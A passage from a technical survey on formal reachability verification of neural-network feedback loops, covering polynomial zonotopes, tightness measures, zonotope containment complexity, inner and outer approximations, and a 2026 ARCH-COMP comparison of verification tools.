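Ladner and Althoff tried to prove that a network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer classified a handwritten digit robustly. They first replaced the network with a smaller one whose error they could bound. Polynomial zonotopes alone took 0.16 seconds but did not prove robustness. Recursively splitting the output set proved it in 23.22 seconds, and lowering exponents proved it in 0.27 seconds without splitting.

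They also tested randomly generated networks. For ReLU networks with ten outputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, lowering exponents before the reduction shrank the final bounding box to 0.0004 of its volume on average. In ten dimensions, this is equivalent to making every side a little less than half as long. Splitting was still more precise, with sides about half the length of these shortened ones. All of these tests are single passes through a network, so they do not show how the added errors develop around a loop.

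### Linear fits in later layers

The verifier can also stop the degree from growing in some layers by using the zonotope relaxation there, since a linear map of the neuron's input creates no new products. For the ACAS Xu networks, the 2022 paper used quadratics in the first two of six layers and linear fits in the rest. With five inputs, this limits the polynomial to degree 4 and 125 merged terms. Six quadratic layers would allow degree 64 and about 11.2 million terms.

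Combined with splitting the initial set, this solved five selected ACAS Xu problems in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds each. The fastest competition tool on these problems, nnenum, took 0.05 to 0.41 seconds. The paper leaves open how to choose automatically which layers should be quadratic. The method does not use the more precise fit in later layers, even though an unstable neuron there can have a large misfit.

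### The 2022 comparison

The paper's main test compared polynomial zonotopes with other tools on feedback loops, using 18 combinations of plant and activation function. The table shows ten of these combinations, with run times in seconds. TORA is a cart with a rotating weight, B1 to B5 are small nonlinear test systems, and Sherlock is a tool that fits one polynomial to the whole network.

| Loop | State variables | Activation | Fastest other tool | Polynomial zonotopes |
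|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | ReLU | Sherlock, JuliaReach: 1 | 1 |
| Unicycle | 3 | ReLU | JuliaReach: 93 | 3 |
| TORA | 4 | ReLU | Sherlock: 30 | 13 |
| Cruise control | 6 | ReLU | JuliaReach: 1 | 2 |
| Airplane | 12 | ReLU | JuliaReach: 29 | 7 |
| B1 | 2 | Sigmoid | POLAR: 23 | 2 |
| B2 | 2 | Hyperbolic tangent | POLAR: 3 | Not proved |
| B4 | 3 | Sigmoid | POLAR: 4 | 1 |
| B5 | 3 | Hyperbolic tangent | POLAR: 31 | 2 |
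| Cruise control | 6 | Hyperbolic tangent | POLAR: 312 | 2 |

Polynomial zonotopes were usually several times as fast as the next fastest tool. The paper attributes this to lost dependencies in JuliaReach and to growing Taylor model remainders in POLAR and Verisig 2.0. It took the other tools' times from their own publications, so each team had tuned its own tool, but the programs ran on different machines.

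POLAR-Express later needed only 4.5 seconds for the cruise-control loop that had shown the largest speed difference, 156-fold. Most of that difference was therefore probably due to settings or implementation, not to the choice between a box and a zonotope for the remainder.

### Constrained polynomial zonotopes

Two curved sets can overlap in two separate places, and a single polynomial zonotope can't store the result because it is always connected. In their 2020 paper on constrained polynomial zonotopes, Kochdumper and Althoff solve this by adding polynomial equations for the factors:

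$$\left\{c + \sum_i\Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)g_i \;:\; \sum_i\Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{R_{ki}}\Big)a_i = b,\;\; -1 \le \alpha_k \le 1\right\}.$$

The matrix $R$ holds the exponents in the equations. To intersect two sets, the verifier keeps the factors and equations of both and adds equations that set their points equal. Unions also have an exact representation.

The equations allow the set to have kinks, so it can store the pairs $(x, |x|)$ exactly, with $x = \alpha_1$, $|x| = (1 + \alpha_2)/2$ and the single equation $(1+\alpha_2)^2 = 4\alpha_1^2$. The second coordinate can't be negative because $\alpha_2 \ge -1$, so the equation leaves exactly the two segments of the graph. An equation $\alpha_k^2 = 1$ restricts the factor $\alpha_k$ to $-1$ or $1$, so every hybrid zonotope is also a constrained polynomial zonotope.

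Storing a ReLU network exactly in this form takes a number of factors and equations proportional to the number of neurons. Checking whether the set intersects an unsafe region is still hard, because it requires deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in a box. This is at least as hard as the same check for hybrid zonotopes, and mixed-integer linear program solvers do not handle general polynomial equations.

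### Symbolic polynotopes

Trapiello and colleagues keep more dependencies by labelling every factor, including those that represent errors. Their symbolic polynotope is a polynomial in these factors. If an error from one neuron reaches the state along two paths, the verifier can combine or cancel its contributions. Products of error and state factors also remain terms of the polynomial, whereas the 2022 method replaces them with new independent factors.

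The drawback is again a longer polynomial. In one example from Trapiello and colleagues, a neuron's input is $0.5 - 0.5s_1 + s_1s_2$, which has two terms besides the constant. After one quadratic fit, the output has six terms besides the constant, including one for the new error factor. To limit the growth, they suggest lowering the maximum degree or replacing the terms that have the shortest generators with a few independent factors.

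In tests on random ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and 100 neurons per layer, the polynotope computation took 0.18 seconds for one hidden layer and 3.33 seconds for four. The plotted sets follow the curved outputs closely, but the paper gives no numerical measure of tightness, and the input set was only 0.2 wide in each direction.

Their feedback loops use symbolic zonotopes, the simpler version with only linear terms, and at most 200 factors. This version completed 20,000 plant steps of TORA in 1.5 seconds. It failed on a double pendulum with a larger initial set until the verifier divided that set into 20 parts, which took 5.1 seconds in total. These results support using labelled factors, but they do not show whether quadratic terms would be worth their computation time in a loop.

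### Chebyshev fits

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, keep the set representation but change how the polynomial is fitted. Many verifiers expand smooth functions in a Taylor series around the centre of the input range. This series converges only as far from the centre as the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For the standard sigmoid centred at 0, this distance is $\pi$, so no Taylor polynomial of any degree can approximate it reliably on inputs much beyond $\pm3.14$. If the sigmoid is ten times as steep, the limit is $\pm0.314$.

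A Chebyshev approximation fits the function over the whole interval instead of at a single point. Xie and Alanwar prove that its error falls geometrically with the degree on any interval, and that the required degree grows linearly with the interval's width. In their simplest example, $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide.

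In Xie and Alanwar's measurements, the widest range that Taylor polynomials could handle was within 2 percent of the predicted limit by degree 32. Chebyshev polynomials passed that limit at about degree 20. Both degrees are far above the 2 to 4 that most experiments with feedback loops use. The benefit appeared at much lower degrees for softmax functions, which turn a network's outputs into probabilities. There, Chebyshev fits of degree 1 certified decisions that needed degree 8 with Taylor polynomials. They also report feedback loops in which the Taylor sets diverged but the Chebyshev sets proved the property. These proofs hold for a discrete-time version of the plant, and covering the continuous motion would require an additional error bound.

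The theory does not cover ReLU neurons, because a ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink. For plants described by polynomials, the fit makes no difference, since the verifier can insert the set into the polynomials directly. In 280 paired runs on two such plants, the two methods returned identical sets. Xie and Alanwar found that at high degrees, the boxes in which they store the remainders limited the precision of their sets, rather than the plant's dynamics.

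## Measuring how conservative a reachable set is

When an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the safety check is inconclusive, and it helps to know how far the computed set extends beyond the true one. The common measures of this excess can rank the same sets in opposite orders. Most of these measures are also hard to compute, and the true set is usually unknown.

### Four measures that disagree

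Let $R$ be the exact reachable set, $O$ a computed set that contains it, and $n$ the number of state variables. The volume ratio compares their sizes. Raghuraman and Koeln take the $n$-th root,

$$\left(\frac{V(O)}{V(R)}\right)^{1/n},$$

which makes values from different dimensions comparable. In 12 dimensions, a box that is twice as wide as necessary in every direction has 4,096 times the volume but a ratio of 2. A box that is 4,096 times too long in one direction and exact in the other eleven also has a ratio of 2.

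The Hausdorff distance is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which every point of $O$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point of $R$. The support gap in a unit direction $\ell$ is $\rho_O(\ell) - \rho_R(\ell)$, which is how much further $O$ extends in that direction than $R$. The bounding-box radius is half the diagonal of the smallest axis-aligned box around a set, and the excess is the radius of $O$ minus the radius of $R$. The RAZeR experiments used a similar measure, the sum of the box's half-widths.

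If both sets are convex, the Hausdorff distance equals the largest support gap over all directions. Let $p$ be the point of $O$ farthest from $R$, and let $q$ be the point of $R$ nearest to $p$. Since $R$ is convex, none of its points extends further than $q$ in the direction from $q$ to $p$, so the gap in this direction is at least the Hausdorff distance. No gap can be larger, because all of $O$ lies within that distance of $R$.

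The exact set of pairs $(x, |x|)$ is not convex, and the measures differ in this case. The table compares the set with four enclosures from earlier sections: the convex hull, the box, and the bands from two quadratic fits of the ReLU.

| Set | Area | Hausdorff distance | Largest support gap | Box radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Convex hull | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.12 |
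| Box | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Band from the closed-form quadratic | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
| Band from the tighter quadratic | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.18 |

The volume ratio is undefined for all four enclosures because the exact area is 0. The hull and the box have the same Hausdorff distance because both contain the point $(0, 1)$, which is 0.71 from the nearest reachable point. The support gap of the hull is 0 in every direction, as it is for any convex hull. The tighter quadratic has the smallest area and the smallest Hausdorff distance, but it is the only enclosure whose bounding box is larger than that of the reachable set.

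Unlike the Hausdorff distance and the box radius, the volume ratio does not depend on the units, because a change of units multiplies both volumes by the same factor. An invertible affine plant step without disturbance also multiplies both volumes by the same factor, so it never changes the ratio, even if it stretches the excess towards an obstacle.

### Which measure matters for a safety property

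If the unsafe set is a half-space $\ell^\top x \ge g$, only the support gap in direction $\ell$ matters. The true safety margin is $g - \rho_R(\ell)$, and the verifier can prove safety exactly when the gap is smaller than this margin. All other excess is harmless, including the area a convex hull adds between the pieces. For a target region with flat sides, one gap matters for each side. For the altitude limits in the earlier quadrotor test, only the upward and downward gaps matter. A measure that sums the widths of all 12 state variables would include eleven that have no effect on this property.

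For an obstacle of any other shape, the computed set cannot touch the obstacle if the reachable set stays more than $\varepsilon$ away from it and the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is at most $\varepsilon$. The pairs $(x, |x|)$ stay about 0.39 away from the earlier unsafe disc, which has centre $(0, 0.7)$ and radius 0.1. Both quadratic bands have a Hausdorff distance smaller than this, so they are certain to prove safety. The hull has a distance of 0.71, which gives no guarantee, and it does contain the disc. But a large Hausdorff distance doesn't mean that the proof will fail, because the excess may be away from the obstacle.

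Volume is a reasonable measure for comparing tools when the unsafe states are not yet known. If a point-sized obstacle is equally likely to be anywhere in some region, the probability of a false alarm is the excess volume divided by the region's volume. With the box $[-1,1] \times [0,1]$ as the region, this probability is 50 percent for the hull and 100 percent for the box. For a given property, volume can be misleading, as in the earlier reduction that added 0.6 percent to the area but made the proof fail.

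### Why exact measurement is hard

Suppose $R$ and $O$ are both zonotopes with known generators. The volume of a zonotope with $p$ generators is

$$V = 2^n \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_n} \left|\det(g_{i_1}, \dots, g_{i_n})\right|,$$

where the sum runs over every choice of $n$ generators. The earlier five-generator zonotope in the plane needs 10 determinants. A zonotope of order 10 in 12 dimensions has 120 generators and needs $\binom{120}{12}$, or about $10^{16}$. At a million determinants per second, this would take more than 300 years.

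Random sampling can estimate the volume instead. The simplest way is to draw points from the bounding box and count how many lie in the set. But a ball in 12 dimensions fills only 0.03 percent of its bounding box, so very few points would land in a round set. Methods that take a random walk inside the set scale better with dimension.

Testing whether a single point lies in a zonotope is easy. Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, use the linear program

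$$\nu(p) = \min \|\gamma\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad G\gamma = p - c,$$

where $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the factors. The point $p$ is in the zonotope exactly when $\nu(p) \le 1$. One zonotope is inside another if this holds for all its points, so the verifier has to maximise $\nu$ over the inner zonotope. Since $\nu$ is convex, the maximum is at a corner, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension.

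Kulmburg and Althoff prove that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. A single corner of the inner zonotope that lies outside the other disproves containment, and one linear program can check whether a given corner does. But no method can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof holds even when the inner set is a cube. Hausdorff distances between zonotopes are hard to compute for the same reason, since the distance from one zonotope to another is zero exactly when the second contains the first.

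If the dimension is fixed, an algorithm can decide whether one zonotope contains another in polynomial time by checking every side of the outer one. However, 120 generators in 12 dimensions can produce $2\binom{120}{11}$ sides, or about $2.3 \times 10^{15}$. In *Open Problem*, Froese and colleagues (2025) asked whether an algorithm could confine the exponential growth to a factor that depends only on the dimension. They also note that deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere is equivalent to deciding that one zonotope does not contain another, so measuring how loose a zonotope is can, in the worst case, be as hard as verifying a small network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026) proves that this network problem is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, which rules out the algorithm Froese and colleagues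 asked about, under a standard assumption.

### Bounds from both sides

A verifier can instead bound the distance from below and above, and Sadraddini and Tedrake describe how to do both. For convex sets, the support gap in any direction is a lower bound, so the largest of many gaps may underestimate the distance. For an upper bound, they find the smallest box that can be added to one zonotope so that it passes their linear test for containing the other.

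One of their examples has two overlapping zonotopes, with the Hausdorff distance between them measured in the maximum norm. The linear program gives an upper bound of 3 on this distance. The four coordinate directions give support gaps of at most 2, but the direction $(3,1)$, scaled for this norm, gives a gap of 3. The distance is therefore exactly 3, though sampling only the coordinate directions would have given 2.

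The upper bound depends on a containment test that can miss true containments. In the earlier random trials, the resulting error never exceeded 10 percent. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) later supported the test's good results in practice with a proof of its precision. The worst-case guarantees are much weaker. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier polynomial-time algorithm whose error factor grows with the square root of the number of generators, and presents a randomised algorithm with a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n/\log n}$.

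For 12 state variables this expression is about 2.2, and the guaranteed factor is that number times an unspecified constant. We therefore cannot use the guarantee to determine whether a set is 5 percent too large. Eisenbrand and colleagues prove that the factor is the best possible if the algorithm can only test whether individual points lie in the outer set. They know of no better algorithm for two zonotopes with known generators, though one might exist.

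### The sandwich bound

These methods compare two known sets, while the exact reachable set is usually unknown. An inner approximation $I$, which contains only reachable states, solves this problem. Since $I \subseteq R \subseteq O$, every point of $O$ is at least as close to $R$ as it is to $I$. Therefore

$$d_H(R, O) \le d_H(I, O).$$

Since $R$ is contained in $O$, the same number also bounds the error of the inner set. Similarly, the support gap between $O$ and $I$ bounds the gap between $O$ and $R$, and $V(O)/V(I)$ bounds $V(O)/V(R)$. However, we cannot tell from a large distance between $I$ and $O$ which of the two is loose.

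An inner approximation, like an exact set, proves a loop unsafe if it overlaps the unsafe set. Raghuraman and Koeln note that inner approximations are generally considered harder to compute than outer ones.

A zonotope, though, is simple to reduce from the inside. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, replace two generators $g_i$ and $g_j$ with their sum or difference. This forces the two generators' factors to be equal or opposite, which can only remove points. They choose the pair that minimizes the length of $g_i$ times the length of the part of $g_j$ perpendicular to it. This product is small when the generators are short or nearly parallel.

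In the earlier zonotope with generators $(3,0)$, $(1,2)$, $(0.4,0.2)$, $(-0.1,0.3)$ and $(0.3,-0.3)$, this rule selects the last two and replaces them with their difference, $(-0.4, 0.6)$. The area falls from 43.12 to 42.88. Scott's outer reduction to four generators had an area of 43.36, so the two reductions bracket the true area to within about 1 percent. The Hausdorff distance between them is 0.27. This bound equals the true error of the outer reduction here because the two reductions are inexact in different directions.

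Yang and Ozay use the same idea to judge their inner sets. They work backwards from a target, computing the states from which a controller can reach it whatever the disturbance does. Each backward step subtracts the effect of the disturbance, but the difference of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. They therefore enclose the disturbance in a zonotope whose generators are shortened copies $\alpha_i g_i$ of the current set's generators $g_i$, so the subtraction leaves $(1 - \alpha_i)g_i$. Using a zonotope that fits inside the disturbance set instead gives an outer set, and the distance between the two results bounds the error of both. The method assumes a linear plant and freely chosen control inputs, so it does not directly cover a fixed neural controller.

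Sadraddini and Tedrake use optimisation to search for good inner sets. In one example, a 22-dimensional polytope describes the states that a controller can bring to the origin in 20 steps, together with the control inputs. Computing its exact projection onto the two state variables requires eliminating 20 variables and gives a polygon with 28 sides. Their method fits a polygon with four or six sides inside the projection and bounds the distance between the two without computing the projection.

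### Inner sets for neural loops

For loops with smooth activation functions, Goubault and Putot's tool RINO (2022) computes inner and outer sets from the same information, which is a range for the derivatives of the final state with respect to the initial state. Take one state variable with initial values between $c - r$ and $c + r$, and let $f$ map the initial state to the final one. If the slope of $f$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, with $a > 0$, then

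$$[f(c) - ar,\; f(c) + ar] \;\subseteq\; R \;\subseteq\; [f(c) - br,\; f(c) + br].$$

The outer bound holds because $f$ cannot rise faster than $b$. The inner bound holds because $f$ rises by at least $ar$ on each side of the centre, and a continuous function takes every value in between.

For example, let $x_{t+1} = x_t - \tfrac12\tanh(x_t)$ with initial states between $-1$ and 1. The slope lies between 0.5 and 0.79, so the inner set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and the outer set is $[-0.79, 0.79]$. The sandwich bound on the error is 0.29. The true range is $[-0.62, 0.62]$, so the outer set's actual error is 0.17. Splitting the initial interval in half and treating the parts separately moves the inner endpoints to $\pm 0.52$ and the outer endpoints to $\pm 0.66$, which halves the bound to 0.145.

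The gap between the inner and outer sets widens over several steps because the slope ranges multiply. After five steps, the inner set is $\pm 0.031$ and the outer set is $\pm 0.104$, while the true range is $\pm 0.045$. If the slope range includes zero at any step, the inner set shrinks to a single point.

With several state variables, an inner range for each variable does not give an inner box. If $x$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, $|x|$ takes every value from 0 to 1, but most combinations of values from these two ranges never occur as a pair $(x, |x|)$. Goubault and Putot obtain a joint inner box by using each initial variable to steer only one final variable and treating it as a disturbance for the others. Suppose one step maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + 0.2x_2,\; 0.2x_1 + x_2)$ and both variables start between $-1$ and 1. Each final variable can range from $-1.2$ to 1.2, but the joint box guarantees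 only $-0.8$ to 0.8 for each, because the steering variable contributes up to 1 in either direction and the other variable can cancel up to 0.2 of that.

This method is poorly suited to ReLU controllers, whose slopes jump at every kink. For these loops, an unfinished run of the exact method can supply an inner set. Each piece that the splitting algorithm has carried through to the last step contains only reachable states, as does any union of such pieces. A verifier that runs out of time can still use the finished pieces to look for violations or to bound the error of an over-approximation. The region-by-region search of Vincent and Schwager suits this use because it finishes one piece at a time.

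### Refining until the property is decided

For linear plants, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* combines these ideas into a complete procedure. The user doesn't choose a time step or a zonotope order. The algorithm takes a permitted Hausdorff distance $\varepsilon$ and bounds each source of error separately:

1. Trajectories curve between two points in time, and the zonotope that covers them also contains other states. This error affects only the current time step.
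2. The set of states that the disturbance can add during a step is only an approximation. This error accumulates.
3. Within a step, the algorithm uses the disturbance's full effect from the beginning, although it builds up gradually. This error also affects only the current step.
4. Order reduction replaces generators by a box. This error accumulates.

The errors add up without the stretching factor $m$ from the earlier recursion. The algorithm maps the initial set and each new disturbance contribution directly to their final positions, so it never sends an old error through the plant again.

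The bound for each reduction is the radius of the box around the removed generators. For Girard's reduction of the five-generator zonotope, this bound was almost ten times the true error, so the algorithm may keep more generators than necessary.

Reduction may add error up to a fixed share of the limit $\varepsilon$, and this allowance grows evenly over time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a share of 20 percent and a horizon of two seconds, all reductions in the first second together may add at most 0.001. The remaining error depends on the time step. Halving the step cuts the accumulating error per step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total falls by about half. The algorithm can therefore always meet the limit by taking short enough steps and skipping reduction if necessary.

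The known error also provides the inner set. The outer set $O$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $R$, so the algorithm keeps only the points around which a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ fits inside $O$, all of which are reachable. There is no simple formula for this set if $O$ is a zonotope, so the algorithm replaces the ball with a polytope that contains it and has only $2n$ corners. The resulting inner set is a constrained zonotope, which takes much more memory than $O$. If $O$ has 120 generators in 12 dimensions, the inner set has 2,880 factors and 276 equations. The polytope is also larger than the ball by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$, so the algorithm has to compute the outer set more precisely.

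To verify a property, the algorithm picks an initial $\varepsilon$ based on a few simulations and computes both sets. The system is safe if the outer set satisfies the property and unsafe if the inner set violates it. Otherwise, the algorithm reduces $\varepsilon$ to between 10 and 90 percent of its previous value and recomputes the sets. The table gives results for five standard test problems, including a model of an International Space Station module. The last column gives the time for CORA with settings chosen by experts.

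| Problem | State variables | Result | Rounds | Time (s) | CORA, tuned by hand (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 1,000 | Safe | 1 | 59 | 9.3 |
| Space station, constant inputs | 273 | Safe | 1 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Space station, constant inputs, stricter limit | 273 | Unsafe | 4 | 10 | 0.072 |
| Space station, varying inputs | 270 | Safe | 2 | 75 | 59 |
| Space station, varying inputs, stricter limit | 270 | Unsafe | 3 | 191 | 38 |

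The times for the unsafe problems are not directly comparable, because the automated method proves a violation while the other tools only fail to prove safety. In a traffic scenario with six other vehicles and a road boundary made of 460 polytopes, the method proved a planned route safe in 64 seconds after two refinements.

The algorithm can fail to reach a verdict in two cases, although the paper calls it complete. If some state variables have no uncertainty, the reachable set is flat and no ball fits inside it, so the inner set is empty at every $\varepsilon$. This was the case for the planned route, so the method could not have proved that route unsafe. The refinement also never ends if the reachable set only just touches the unsafe region, because the outer set always overlaps that region and the inner set never does.

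New error bounds would not be enough to apply the method to a neural feedback loop, because shrinking the outer set is only valid if the exact set is convex. For example, if the reachable set is the outline of a square two units wide, the filled square has a Hausdorff distance of 1 from it. Moving the filled square's boundary inwards by 1 leaves only the centre, which the loop cannot reach. A linear plant has a convex reachable set at any single time if the initial states and disturbances form convex sets, but a ReLU controller can bend the set into a shape like this outline. The method would still work as long as the whole set stays in one affine region of the network.

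### What simulated trajectories can tell us

Most papers on neural loops measure tightness by comparing the computed set with simulations, which are easy to run for any plant and controller. Apart from numerical error, every simulated end state is reachable, so these states form an inner set of isolated points. The largest value of $\ell^\top x$ among them is a lower bound on $\rho_R(\ell)$. If the computed set extends only slightly further in direction $\ell$, it must be tight in that direction.

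The tightness scores in the earlier adaptive-tuning experiments work this way, so a score near 1 is good evidence of a tight set. A low score can mean either that the computed set is loose or that the simulations missed the extreme states.

Random simulations are more likely to miss the extreme states as the number of variables grows. Suppose the final state is the sum of 12 initial variables, each between $-1$ and 1, so its true maximum is 12. With 1,000 initial states drawn uniformly at random, the largest simulated value is typically around 6.3, so an exact reachable set would score only about 0.5. Drawing random corners of the initial box instead usually gives a maximum of 10 or 12. This works well for a linear map, but with a neural controller, the most extreme states can come from initial states inside the box.

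Samples also give no certainty about the states between them. Even for a convex reachable set, 1,000 safe runs do not prove safety. If one in a thousand initial states leads to a failure, 1,000 independent runs have a 37 percent chance of missing every failure. If the reachable set is not convex, the hull of the samples may contain unreachable states. The hull is then not an inner approximation, so the sandwich bound on the Hausdorff distance does not apply.

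Random tests of containment have the same asymmetry. *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, by Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, proposes two randomised methods that quickly confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability. A sampled point outside the outer zonotope proves that containment fails, but if every sample lies inside, an unsampled corner of the inner set may still lie outside.

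## How verification tools choose between size and precision

A verification tool needs a method for propagating sets through the network and one for propagating them through the plant, and its settings limit how large those sets can become. Five tools for neural feedback loops differ in these methods and settings. Since 2023, the organisers of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, have run all entries in the neural-control category on the same server. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round.

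### What each tool stores

| Tool | Plant | Network | What grows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Star sets if linear, zonotopes if nonlinear | Star sets | Pieces, or variables and inequalities | Choice of exact or relaxed method |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | Generators | Order reduction |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | Zonotopes | Generators within a control step | Degree limits, conversion after each step |
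| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | Affine bounds | Number of subsets | Number of splits |
| immrax | Boxes or polytopes | Affine bounds | Number of subsets | Fixed number of sides |

NNV uses the star-set algorithms described earlier. *Verification Methods*, a page by the tool's developers, VeriVITAL, recommends exact splitting for small networks and makes the triangle relaxation the default. According to VeriVITAL's *Adding New Reachability Methods*, the `relaxFactor` setting controls the fraction of unstable neurons whose input ranges come from interval bounds instead of linear programs. Using interval bounds saves time but not memory, because every relaxed neuron still adds a variable and three inequalities. It can even make the star set larger, because a linear program would sometimes have shown that a neuron is stable and needs no new variable. The cruise-control example in VeriVITAL's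 *Neural Network Control Systems* runs the relaxation for 50 control steps, and none of its options limits how many variables accumulate.

Tran and colleagues explain that NNV switches to CORA's zonotopes to analyze a nonlinear plant. A zonotope cannot represent a star set's inequalities, so NNV loses them each time it goes from analyzing the network to analyzing the plant.

CORA avoids this loss by using polynomial zonotopes for both parts of the loop. It can also automatically refine its polynomial fits to individual neurons. Before attempting a proof, it simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation does not bound numerical error.

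JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. It has three main settings: `orderT` limits the degree in time, `orderQ` limits the degree in the initial state, and `abstol` sets the absolute error tolerance. The JuliaReach team set `orderQ` to 1 for all its 2026 results with these settings, so the polynomials have only constant and linear terms in the state. With 12 state variables, such a polynomial has at most 13 terms after a time step, compared with 1,820 at degree 4.

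The low degree makes it easy to convert a Taylor model to a zonotope, because a Taylor model with only linear terms and a remainder box describes the same set as a zonotope with up to $2n$ generators. The conversion back is harder because the generators that the network adds for its approximation errors have to go into the remainder, where they lose their relation to one another. Schilling and colleagues designed JuliaReach's conversion scheme to keep this loss from accumulating until the result is useless. They report that JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse all the problems of an annual competition. The competition has since added problems that JuliaReach has not solved.

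CROWN-Reach also uses Flow\* to compute Taylor models of the plant, but it bounds the network with affine functions from CROWN. It inserts the Taylor model of the state into these functions, so the bounds on the control still depend on the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) gives the reason for combining the two methods. When a linear Taylor model is propagated forward through the network, each layer is relaxed without accounting for later layers, and the errors accumulate. Higher-degree Taylor models can take too much computation. CROWN works backwards from the output, so its bounds account for the later layers.

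The method in that paper gives CROWN's two bounds the same slope to turn them back into a Taylor model, so the control becomes one affine function plus an interval. This is convenient but can be looser than using different slopes. For a ReLU neuron with inputs from $-1$ to 3, two parallel bounds enclose the same parallelogram as the zonotope relaxation, with an area of 3. If the lower bound can have its own slope, the area falls to 2.

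CROWN also works without Taylor models. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the plant and controller as one function, computes bounds on its output and uses them as the input set for the next step. If the bounds are boxes, each step loses the relations between the state variables, as merging sets into a box does.

The last tool, immrax, turns the motion of a whole set into a single trajectory of a larger system. For a box, this system has two variables per state variable, one for each end of its range. Each end moves at the most extreme rate that can occur on that side of the box. The storage needed for the box stays constant, but the box can become very loose. For example, the plant $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1$ rotates the state. The half-widths of the box follow $\dot r_1 = r_2$ and $\dot r_2 = r_1$, so a square becomes $e^{2\pi} \approx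 535$ times as wide during one full turn. A second algorithm in immrax uses polytopes and the linearised motion around a central trajectory, so the sides can rotate with the state.

### The 2026 competition

CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in 2026. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances because some have several controllers or initial conditions. The server had a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. NNV last took part in 2025, but its developers still enter it in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for networks without a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists both NNV's exact and over-approximate star methods.

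The table gives run times in seconds for the problems in which the tools had to prove a property. Numbers in parentheses show how many subsets a team divided the initial set into. Where there is no number, Sasaki and colleagues don't mention any splitting.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 65.6 (240) |
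| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown, 5.6 | 67.3 (225) | 824.7 (72) |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 (1,024) | Unknown, 9.5 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 (recursive splitting) | 134.9 (640) | Not verified |
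| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 (25) | 7.6 |

CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 21 of the 23 instances, though CORA solved one of them only for a smaller initial set. JuliaReach settled 15 of the 17 for which it has a result. These totals are weak evidence about set representations, because eight instances come from VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance problem that CORA and CROWN-Reach decided in under half a second each. The property should hold for every acceleration a pilot may choose, but the tools were allowed to fix the acceleration at either the middle value or the worst one. Five of these eight instances violate the property, so a single violating run is enough to settle each of them.

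The airplane benchmark is also less demanding than one would expect from its 12 state variables. All three tools that analysed it found a run that leaves the safe set. The benchmark therefore tests how well a tool finds counterexamples, but does not test whether the tool's sets are tight enough for a proof.

### Splitting instead of a richer representation

The quadrotor is the only loop with 12 state variables for which the tools had to prove a property. It has the same altitude limits as the earlier POLAR test and the widest of that test's initial sets, with three positions and three velocities between $-0.4$ and 0.4. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds, 104 times as long. Its team had split the range of each position into eight parts and the range of one velocity into two, which produced 1,024 subsets. These ran in parallel, so the total processor time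 may have been much longer.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's result for a quadrotor was unsound. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues plotted the sets together with simulations and listed the property as verified.

JuliaReach's sets were too loose to solve the full problem. It did solve a much smaller one, with initial values between $-0.004$ and 0.004, and the 10 seconds in its result table appear to be the time for that problem. Covering the full set of initial values with boxes of that size would take $100^6$, or a trillion, runs. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but the report gives only this size.

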